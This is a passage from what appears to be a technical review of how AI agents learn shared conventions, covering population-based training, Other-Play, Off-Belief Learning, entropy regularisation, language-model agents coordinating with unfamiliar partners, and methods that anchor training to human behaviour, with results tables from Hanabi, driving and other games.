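Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games, in which two agents had to choose matching actions 20 times, meet at one of six landmarks, or build an object in one of five ways. The table gives normalised scores for the case where every convention has a different value. Scores with fixed partners are low partly because many of those partners follow poor conventions.

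| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Across the experiments in which conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay's reported gain with adaptive partners was 10–50%, and its reported loss with fixed partners was 0–5%. The loss was sometimes larger. In a version of the building game where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. The loss comes from trying out other conventions. In the matching game, most other methods adopted a fixed partner's convention within three steps, while ConventionPlay took three to six.

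Followers can also fail when all conventions are equally good. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each of which responds to the levels below. In the building game, it scored 88 with fixed partners but only 9 with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such failures to a deadlock, with each agent waiting for the other to commit.

Some of the adaptive test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which favours ConventionPlay, but the method also did well with partners programmed by hand. All the games had few conventions, and the designer had to specify how many to look for.

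### A pool that grows during training

A pool can also change in response to the agent that learns from it. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, used this idea to train small networks with a vocabulary of 100 words. In their two games, a speaker described a target and a listener had to pick it out. The target was either one of ten photographs, described in English, or one of 15 English sentences, described in German.

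The training loop had four steps:

1. A speaker and a listener learn from 5,000 human descriptions and join the pool.
2. A "meta-speaker" trains with every listener in the pool, and a "meta-listener" with every speaker. Both look for weights that work well after one further learning step, so that they can adapt quickly.
3. The newest speaker trains with the meta-listener, and the newest listener with the meta-speaker, to earn the game's reward.
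4. These two study the human descriptions again and join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

Gupta and colleagues scored the speakers' messages with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human-written text. In the photograph game, their meta-speaker scored 29.3, the best alternative 28.4, and a speaker trained only on the human descriptions 24.2. In the sentence game, the scores were 25.2, 23.9 and 20.8. A different way of choosing words raised the last score to 24.6 without further training, so the meta-speaker's advantage over simpler methods was small in that game.

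The method did better at making separate runs agree. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers paired meta-speakers and meta-listeners across five runs of the photograph game. Agents trained with L2C, an earlier method with a fixed population, were much less consistent with partners from other runs. The human descriptions probably helped too, since they gave every run the same starting language.

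### Why a larger society can fail more reliably

When all the agents in a population are learning, no convention exists at the start, and the number of agents affects which one emerges. Suppose N plain gradient learners hunt in random pairs, with the stag hunt payoffs used so far. The slope of each agent's expected payoff in its own stag probability is four times the average stag probability of the others, minus 3. The group learns to hunt stag if its average starting stag probability is above 3/4, and otherwise learns to hunt hare.

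With independent, uniformly random starts, the success rate falls from 12.5% for two agents to 2.5% for five and 0.25% for ten, because the average of many random starts is nearly always close to one half, which lies in the hare basin. A larger group makes the outcome more certain, whether or not it is the intended one. With payoffs that put the threshold at 1/4, the success rate would instead rise from 87.5% for two agents to 99.75% for ten.

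Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. An agent's strategy is its probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated, p, and after its partner has defected, q. As before, an agent gains overall from cooperating only with a responsive partner, here one whose p − q is above c/b. At each step, every agent follows the exact gradient of its own average payoff against the whole population.

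A population of 2,500 agents with b = 1, c = 0.5 and identical learning rates learned to always defect. When the learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, the population learned generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and also cooperates after about half of all defections. Agents playing this strategy earn about 0.5 per round, compared with almost nothing when everyone defects.

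Slow learners can lead the other agents to cooperate. At first, most partners don't respond strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so all the agents become less forgiving, and many also stop returning cooperation. Slow learners that started with a high p still have it when forgiveness has almost disappeared. By then they play something close to tit-for-tat, so the other agents benefit from cooperating with them. If there are enough of these slow learners, the others learn to cooperate and later to forgive.

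Unequal rates matter mainly in this early phase. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents the same low rate once forgiveness had collapsed, the population still learned to cooperate. When they introduced unequal rates only at that point, the population still learned to defect.

The simulations were repeated with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. With ten agents, runs with the same settings could end in either cooperation or defection across much of the range of settings. With 1,000 agents, runs with the same settings almost always ended the same way. A higher benefit-to-cost ratio favoured cooperation, and a wider spread of learning rates lowered the ratio that cooperation required.

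If a small population succeeds in three of ten runs, a larger one may therefore never succeed, because it averages out the lucky starts behind those three successes. Changing the payoffs or the spread of learning rates is more promising than enlarging the population, and the designer should test the change at the intended population size. Adding a little noise to each update could also help. It led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners on their own still defected. These agents had only two parameters each and knew their exact gradients, so the effect of unequal learning rates on neural networks remains to be tested.

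### When members prefer different conventions

Agreement is harder when all agents would benefit from a shared convention but prefer different ones. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, using 24 independent learners in a field of berries. The berries have up to five colours, and an agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries of one colour ripen faster the more of them there are, so the agents can eat the most when the whole field is a single colour. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, but this takes time they could spend eating. They can also zap each other, which temporarily removes the target from the game.

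| Colours at the start | Favourite colours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same for all | Highest harvest |
| One | Four equal groups | Highest harvest |
| Five | The same for all | Lower harvest |
| Five | Four equal groups | Lowest harvest |

In the third case, the agents agree, but they stop replanting when about 58% of the berries are the same colour. Each agent would benefit if the share rose further, but does better by eating while others replant. This free-rider problem appears once a convention is well established.

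The fourth case adds the start-up problem. While no colour is common, an agent that plants its favourite may be wasting its time, because the other groups are planting theirs. Köster and colleagues varied the size of the largest group and found high harvests only when it made up a large share of the population, and even then some runs failed.

Longer training sometimes resolved the conflict. In one run, 11 agents preferred red and three smaller groups preferred other colours. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the blue group and then the yellow group began to plant red, and the agents spent less time replanting each other's berries. A berry of another colour is worth half as much to an agent as one of its preferred colour, but the agent can still gain if the field produces more than twice as many berries.

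The first two cases suggest a simpler approach for the designer, which is to start training with the intended convention already in place. This may work even when agents would not discover the convention themselves. Agents with different tastes left a single-colour field alone, although they could not create one from a mixed field. Even a population in which everyone preferred red didn't replace a field of yellow berries.

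### Learning from public sanctions

Agents can also push each other towards one convention by punishing those who depart from it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed agents that learn what to punish from what the group punishes. When an agent comes within range of another, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it counts as approval. Every agent can see all of these events and the situations in which they happened.

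Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent also has a built-in motive to punish when its classifier predicts disapproval. The agents don't share their rewards or policies, so the method would suit vehicles from competing companies. People could also take part, for example by honking at a car that drives badly.

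This design addresses both problems in the berry field. Suppose a few agents happen to zap those who plant blue. The classifiers learn to classify planting blue as disapproved of, more agents punish it, and planting blue becomes less rewarding. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps a group settle on one way of cooperating and can also discourage free-riding. In two collective action problems, groups of these agents learned norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average reward per agent.

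However, nothing in this process compares the norm with its alternatives. The classifier predicts what the group punishes, not what would benefit it, so an accident early in training can establish a norm against the better convention. Vinitsky and colleagues accept this as a property human norms share, since some human norms preserve inefficient or unfair arrangements and others are pointless. Another risk is that their method counts an agent that ignores bad behaviour as approving of it. A designer can't infer from consistent punishment that a norm is good, and should compare the group's reward with what it would earn under other norms.

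## When several conventions are equally good

Training in a population doesn't stop separate runs from ending up with different conventions. When the payoffs favour neither convention, learning rules designed to find higher rewards don't help. A designer can instead train agents to avoid choices that a stranger could just as well make differently.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both agents receive the payoff shown.

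| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Successful self-play ends with both agents choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2, and either convention earns a reward of 2. Two agents from separate runs get 2 if their conventions match and −2 if they don't, so they average 0. The third action earns 1 whatever the partner does, so it is worse than either convention for agents that trained together but better on average for agents from separate runs.

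### Symmetries and Other-Play

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged. For a relabelling φ, this means that

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a) and P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where R is the reward for the agents' actions a in state s, and P is the probability of moving to state s′. The agents' observations must match in the same way. In the game above, swapping actions 1 and 2 for both agents is a symmetry, but swapping actions 1 and 3 is not. Stag and hare are not symmetric either, because their payoffs differ.

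Agents that settle on action 1 break the symmetry, since nothing in the game distinguishes it from action 2. Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, removes the benefit of doing so. It trains a pair of policies to maximise

J_OP(π) = average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected reward. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling in each training game, and it observes and acts through that relabelling.

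Suppose the agents choose the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and q₁, q₂, q₃. Their ordinary expected reward is

2(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) + 1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − q₃).

Swapping the partner's first two actions reverses the sign of the first term, so that term averages to zero under Other-Play. This leaves

J_OP = 1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − q₃).

A pair that always chooses action 1 now scores 0, and a pair that always chooses action 3 scores 1. Each agent gains from choosing action 3 more often as long as its partner sometimes chooses another action, so both learn to choose action 3.

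In an example from Hu and colleagues, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Self-play agents get 1 with their training partners but average only about 0.11 with agents trained separately, which may have settled on a different one of the nine identical levers. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever and get 0.9 with either kind of partner. Treutlein and colleagues point out that training with a pool of self-play partners would not find this solution, since none of those partners pulls the 0.9 lever.

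Other-Play is useful only when agents have a safe fallback. If two drivers can only keep left or right, every policy avoids a crash half the time against a randomly relabelled partner, so Other-Play can't improve on chance. It becomes useful if the drivers can also slow down.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the best reinforcement learning method for the game. They trained 12 pairs of agents with each of four methods, using several network designs.

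| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

These 2020 scores are no longer the best, but they show how much agents can gain with partners they didn't train with, while losing little with those they did. The prediction task, in which an agent learns to tell whether its own cards are playable, also helped, probably because it ties play to what the agent knows about its cards.

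The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored 15.75 on average and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, but this didn't carry over to people.

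*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports that another set of 12 Other-Play agents still scored lower in cross-play (16.88) than in self-play (23.1). One reason for the gap is that a convention can be arbitrary without favouring any colour. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change this convention, so Other-Play doesn't discourage it.

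### Why Other-Play agents can still disagree

Treutlein and colleagues proved that several incompatible policies can all be optimal under Other-Play. In their example, two agents pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

Other-Play agents choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both strategies average 0.5 over the two rounds, so Other-Play gives no basis for choosing between them. When a "repeat" agent is paired with a "switch" agent, a match in the first round always leads to a mismatch in the second, so the pair averages −0.5 over the two rounds.

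To break such ties, Treutlein and colleagues trained up to 32 pairs, scored each with a fixed function, and kept the pair with the highest score. The function, a neural network with random weights that all designers share, gives the same score to policies that differ only in their labels. In two small games, this made cross-play close to optimal. They also proved that the method is optimal when designers agree on an algorithm but not on labels.

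They still consider this solution unsatisfactory, because the shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention. They propose letting designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or seeds. A preference for simple strategies might then justify repeating a successful choice, but it is hard to say which ideas count as high-level.

Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* presents a method for learning them, but Forkel and colleagues note that the learned symmetries are only approximate and that the method may not find them all.

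### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning, which doesn't need a list of symmetries, changes what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent interprets those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, while assuming that both will play well from now on. A hint in Hanabi then conveys only its literal content, because a random player's choice of hint reveals nothing more. At each later level, the agent interprets past actions as if the partner had followed the policy from the level below, so conventions build up from a shared starting point.

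In a game called Cat and Dog, for example, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. She can turn a light on or leave it off with no penalty, show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob guesses which animal it is or bails out for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns a reward of 10, and a wrong one brings a penalty of 10. Alice and Bob share all rewards and penalties.

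Alice and Bob could earn 10 by agreeing that turning the light on means cat, or that it means dog. But under first-level Off-Belief Learning, Bob learns nothing from the light. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he bails out for 1. Alice does better by revealing the pet, which earns 10 − 3 = 7. Every run reaches this solution because it doesn't depend on what the light means.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play in three-player Hanabi. The gap was much smaller at every level of Off-Belief Learning. Forkel and colleagues list the original fourth-level agents at 23.38 in self-play and 23.02 in cross-play with three players, and at 24.10 and 23.76 with two.

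The method can't help in the three-action game above, since the agents act once, at the same time, and have no past actions to reinterpret. It can also discard useful information, because an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random will ignore a convention the two have established during the game (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*).

### Strong entropy regularisation

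Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary policy-gradient learning can also avoid breaking symmetries if agents get a large enough bonus for acting randomly. They proved that every cooperative game has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus. Above the threshold, learning reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries.

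When the bonus is overwhelming, learning can come to rest only at completely random play. The proof shows that there is still only one resting point as the bonus's coefficient falls, down to some finite value. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the game always gives a resting point, so when there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that agents follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and store a separate set of action scores for every possible history. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present that case as a conjecture. The type of bonus also matters, because a larger bonus can encourage agents to break a symmetry if they also learn to seek out situations that allow more randomness later.

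In the three-action game, the threshold was between 1.0 and 1.2 in experiments, and a direct calculation gives about 1.10. At a coefficient of 1.2, each agent chooses action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28% of the time. The pair averages about 0.69, less than the 1 it could get by always choosing action 3.

Making the policy greedy after training recovers the lost reward. The agent simply takes whichever action the trained policy makes most likely, which here is always action 3. This works because, at the resting point, an action's score before the softmax is

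Q(a)/α − a constant,

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward with the current partner and α is the entropy coefficient. The most likely action is therefore the best reply to the partner's policy, even if the agent often chose something else during training.

### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked

The size of the entropy bonus made a large difference in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with PPO, the standard method they had used for the earlier cross-play results, but raised the entropy coefficient and made the policies greedy after training.

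| Players | Higher coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 0.32 |

The two-player cross-play score is slightly above the 24.30 that the researchers obtained with their own version of Off-Belief Learning. PPO also took a little over 40 hours per run, compared with more than 240 for Off-Belief Learning. Agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if the coefficients were high and close together, so separate designers may not have to agree on an exact value.

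How PPO estimates how good an action was also matters. It combines the rewards that followed the action with the network's own predictions. If training relies heavily on those predictions, errors that happen to favour one symmetric option can make the agent break the symmetry. In one comparison at a coefficient of 0.05, changing the balance between rewards and predictions lowered the cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.4.

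Each average in these comparisons comes from only four or five runs, a serious weakness. At a coefficient of 0.01, for example, two sets of four runs, all with two players and apparently the same settings, averaged 15.45 and 22.78 in cross-play. The improvement from the higher coefficients is more convincing because it appeared for every number of players and with a second network design.

A larger bonus also helped in Overcooked. Earlier studies had used coefficients of at most 0.1, but in some kitchens the cross-play scores of greedy policies kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.50. When the same agents did not act greedily, they scored much lower because their actions were still too random.

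### Where strong entropy regularisation fails

In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn to play well. Making the policies greedy didn't solve this. The most likely action is the best reply to a partner that acts very randomly, so it may be a poor choice with a competent one.

Cat and Dog has the same problem if the penalty for revealing the pet is 8 instead of 3. The best strategy that doesn't rely on a code is still to reveal it, for a total of 2. But Alice gains from revealing it only if Bob then names the pet correctly at least 89% of the time, even if he otherwise bails out. With a bonus large enough to stop the agents breaking the symmetry, Bob isn't that reliable, so Alice learns to bail out for 1. With Off-Belief Learning, Alice would still reveal the pet, because the method assumes that Bob will play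 well after seeing it.

Forkel and colleagues also give an example in which agents earn a reward of 3 for matching on action 1 or action 2, 2 for matching on action 3, and nothing for a mismatch. While agents act almost at random, actions 1 and 2 earn more on average than action 3, so the trained policy favours both equally. Agents that choose randomly between those two actions average 1.5, although they would earn 2 by always choosing action 3. Other-Play finds this better solution because a pair that always chooses action 1 averages only 1.5 with relabelled partners.

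As with DICE, the outcome that all runs share may be poor. To look for a workable coefficient, a designer can train several runs at each of a wide range of values, make the policies greedy, and compare self-play and cross-play scores.

### Language models that have never played together

Language-model agents can read a game's description and choose an action without training on that game. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this lets them coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In their version of Cat and Dog, revealing the pet costs 5 and Bob gets 0.5 for bailing out. Revealing the pet gives a safe total of 5, so using the light is better only if Bob interprets it correctly more than 75% of the time. The prompts told the models that their partners would be unfamiliar and explained how the pairing would work.

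Many models still relied on the light. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini chose "on" for cat as the usual code, although its written reasoning included the point that neither code was inherently preferable. GPT-5.2's reasoning described "on" for dog as the natural convention. Gemini used its code consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself, but cross-play scores between different models were well below the safe 5.

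The results were similar when models wrote programs to play both roles. Across five models, a program's two halves averaged 9.75 with each other, while halves from different models averaged −0.51. Some programs paired the words alphabetically, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which led to the opposite code. Alphabetical order isn't reliable across languages either, because cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

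Rewording the game changed behaviour even though the payoffs stayed the same. With "red" and "blue" in place of "on" and "off", GPT models revealed the pet more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B did so less often. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 then revealed the pet in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases it turned on the light whichever pet it saw, so the signal carried no information.

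More reasoning had mixed effects. The table shows how often three newer models revealed the pet when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

By contrast, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a convention that didn't exist. Stronger models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the pet far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy that the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed.

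### When wording helps

Wording can also lead different models to the same convention. In another game, a player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal it with action A or C. Two opposite codes each score 10, and a safe alternative scores 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 when they played together, because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Other-Play would have treated the two codes as interchangeable and taken the safe option.

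This advantage disappears when wording and payoffs suggest different choices. In a lever game, agents could coordinate on the lever with the highest payoff, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow, and either rule would have worked if every model had followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest payoff.

Results are more encouraging in full games of Hanabi. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models and found that a mixed team's score was reliably between the scores its weaker and stronger members got when playing with copies of themselves. Cross-play scores also improved as models became more capable. In contrast, many reinforcement-learning agents' scores collapse in cross-play. The difference may arise because language models learn about the game from much of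 the same human writing.

However, even the best models averaged only about 15 to 18 points out of 25, under a rule that let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. Hayler and colleagues found that misunderstandings still occurred in a smaller version of Hanabi. For example, some players assumed that every card a partner hinted at was safe to play, when the partner had not meant that.

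### Shared written principles

Developers who can't agree on a code for every game may still agree on general instructions. Hayler and colleagues call these coordination-friendly definitions and add them to each agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells agents to avoid any signalling code that could be replaced by an equivalent one, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse.

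In Cat and Dog, this was enough for every pair to choose the safe option. The researchers tested all 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself, over five games per pairing. The overall average was 3.3 without help, 4.3 with examples of good coordination from other games, and 5.0 with the written principles.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere. Across nine games in which a model played with a copy of itself, the principles reduced serious failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Models that wrote programs improved mainly in the lever game with the red arrow and in Cat and Dog.

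The principles can also prevent useful conventions. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, partners can agree on a code early and use it for the remaining rounds. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In the card-signalling game, the average score for pairs of programs from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, because the principles discouraged the code that the models already shared.

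The researchers also used language models to search for a better definition. One model repeatedly proposed new wording, and the search favoured versions that helped separately written programs work together in two training games. Under the resulting definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

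This version was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It also worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast when the model chose its own actions, although the search had used only programs. Programs from different models also coordinated slightly better with it. Neither version improved scores in the small Hanabi game. The search used only two training games, and a search over more games might produce more widely useful principles, but developers would still have to adopt the same text.

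### Whether to give up the better convention

Making agents compatible with strangers reduces their reward by half in both the three-action game and the language-model version of Cat and Dog, but by only a tenth in the lever game. If agents will always work with their training partners, ordinary self-play is the better choice.

Information about future partners can also change the decision. In the three-action game, suppose a share x of future partners uses action 1 and the rest use action 2. An agent that always chooses action 1 then averages 2x − 2(1 − x) = 4x − 2, which is more than the safe reward of 1 if x is above 3/4. Other-Play ignores this information because it weights all the relabellings equally.

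These methods also don't suit a designer who wants one particular arbitrary convention. If cars must keep left, training them as though left and right were interchangeable prevents them from learning which side to use. The designer has to break the symmetry, for example by rewarding the correct side or by training on data from people who already drive on it.

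## Holding training to a convention people already use

Drivers in Britain already keep left, and English speakers agree on what "left" means. An agent that joins them needs to follow the same conventions, but it can't identify them from reward alone. It also needs information from the people, usually a record of what they do.

Behavioural cloning, the most direct use of such a record, trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. It needs a lot of data, because a small mistake takes the agent into a situation nobody recorded, where it is likely to make a larger error. The methods below therefore combine human data with a reward.

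### Adding a few observations to the reward

In observationally augmented self-play, a method from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, the agents train together in a simulation, and each one maximises

expected reward + λ Σ ln π(a | s).

The sum is over a few observed pairs of a situation s and an action a. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in situation s, and λ is the weight of the data. After training, one agent moves from the simulation to the real group.

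A little data can be enough because the reward teaches the agent to drive, and the data only has to move training into the basin of attraction of the right convention. Suppose two plain gradient learners play the driving game, each with one observation of someone keeping left. If they keep left with probabilities x and y, the first learner's gradient is 2y − 1 + λ/x, where λ is the weight on the observation. Without the data, a pair with equal starting probabilities learns to keep left only if it starts above 50%. With λ = 0.1 the boundary falls to about 36%, and with λ above 0.125 every start leads to keeping left.

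A constant weight can also create false equilibria. With λ = 0.1, a pair that starts out keeping left less than 36% of the time settles at about 14%, which is not an equilibrium of the driving game. Lowering λ to zero during training removes such outcomes, although this pair would then learn to keep right. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 in their experiments and saw no sign of the problem.

They also prove that, under a simpler learning rule, observations never shrink the basin of the convention they came from, and some enlarge it. Under this rule, two players overwrite their random starting policies with the observed actions, then take turns switching to a best reply. The proof requires that best replies always converge, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply never moves away from it. It also assumes that the observed group is playing an equilibrium,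 because otherwise too many policies would fit so few observations.

### Traffic, a code and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three environments. In the first, ten agents drove to goals on a grid and lost 5 points for hitting each other. Over 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. The new method found the right convention from just 20 observations, two for each agent. Cloning from the same observations did not produce a good driver.

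The second environment was a signalling game with movement. A speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and codes can also use several symbols per landmark. If the speaker always uses the same symbol for a given landmark, its code can in principle be learned from three observations, one for each landmark.

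The researchers did 135 training runs. Agents trained separately in self-play communicated poorly when paired, as expected with so many possible codes. Training on data alone worked for the speaker, which only has to choose a symbol for each landmark, but not for the listener, which also has to learn to steer. With fewer than 1,024 observations, that listener's score was too low to appear on the researchers' chart. With both reward and data, agents in either role scored highly after relatively few observations. These scores are averages, so they don't show what share of runs reached the right code.

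The third environment was a grid stag hunt like the one described earlier, but with no penalty for hunting alone. Independent learners did not learn to hunt together in any run. To create partners that hunted, the researchers had to train them with plants worth nothing and a small reward for hunting alone. Agents trained on the original payoffs often learned to hunt too when they were given a moderate number of observations of these partners. Demonstrations can therefore lead agents to a convention they would almost never reach through reward alone.

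In all three environments, the partners were trained agents that followed one convention. People may mix several conventions, in which case the observations might not single out any equilibrium.

### A penalty for departing from human-like behaviour

With only a few observations, an agent gets little guidance in situations unlike the recorded ones. A reference policy can fill the gaps. The designer clones the human data into a policy h, freezes it, and penalises the agent in every situation it meets by λ times the KL divergence

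Σ h(a) ln(h(a)/π(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions and π is the agent's policy.

The order of the two policies matters. If people pass an obstacle on either side equally often and the agent always passes on the left, this penalty is infinite, but swapping h and π reduces it to ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent instead does something 10% of the time that people never do, and otherwise acts like them, this penalty is 0.11 and the swapped one is infinite. This order preserves the whole range of human behaviour, while the swapped order puts a heavier penalty on actions that people avoid.

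Researchers have used both orders for driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the swapped version, together with a reward for actions that are likely under the reference policy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses the first version to preserve habits that agents learned in one city while they train in another. If the two cities drove on different sides of the road, the penalty would presumably pull the agents towards the wrong side in the new city.

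In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied how much human data the reference policy needs. Their simulated cars earned 1 for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Each version trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The researchers then put one trained car among replays of recorded traffic in 10,000 new scenes.

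| Human driving data | Safe arrivals | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. With only ten minutes, the share of safe arrivals fell, so a poor reference policy can do more harm than good. But the reference policy doesn't have to drive well. The one cloned from 30 minutes of data arrived safely in only 37% of scenes by itself, and self-play corrected most of its errors.

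The penalty also made the cars less aggressive. They kept larger gaps, yielded at intersections, and had milder at-fault collisions. By comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recorded driving had a 1.6% at-fault collision rate when driving among the replays, and its cars hit copies of themselves in 6.1% of cases.

The replayed cars can't react to the agent, so the test shows less about negotiation with human drivers. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate for cars trained with the penalty rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The table also covers only the best trained policies, so it doesn't show how reliably training produces policies that good.

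### What the weight trades off

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) varied the weight λ of the KL penalty in two-player Hanabi. Each agent minimised (1 − λ) times the usual training loss plus λ times the penalty. All the agents started from the same cloned policy. The table shows how often each agent's most likely action matched a person's in unseen games, and how well the agent did in 5,000 games with itself.

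| λ | Human actions predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without the penalty, the agent lost about half of its ability to predict people, although it had started from their play. It scored well when paired with itself but coordinated badly with the cloned policy. Starting from human data is therefore not enough to hold training to a human convention. A heavy penalty, however, preserved the cloned policy's blunders along with its conventions. Self-play scores were highest at intermediate penalty weights.

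### The Hanabi challenge

The same researchers built the challenge to measure coordination with human-like partners. They trained four such partners, called human proxies, using behavioral cloning on more than 147,000 games from an online community, followed by self-play with a KL penalty. Entrants can train on 3,079 open games but can play the proxies only through a server. The table gives average scores with the proxies, out of 25.

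| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a cloned policy | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
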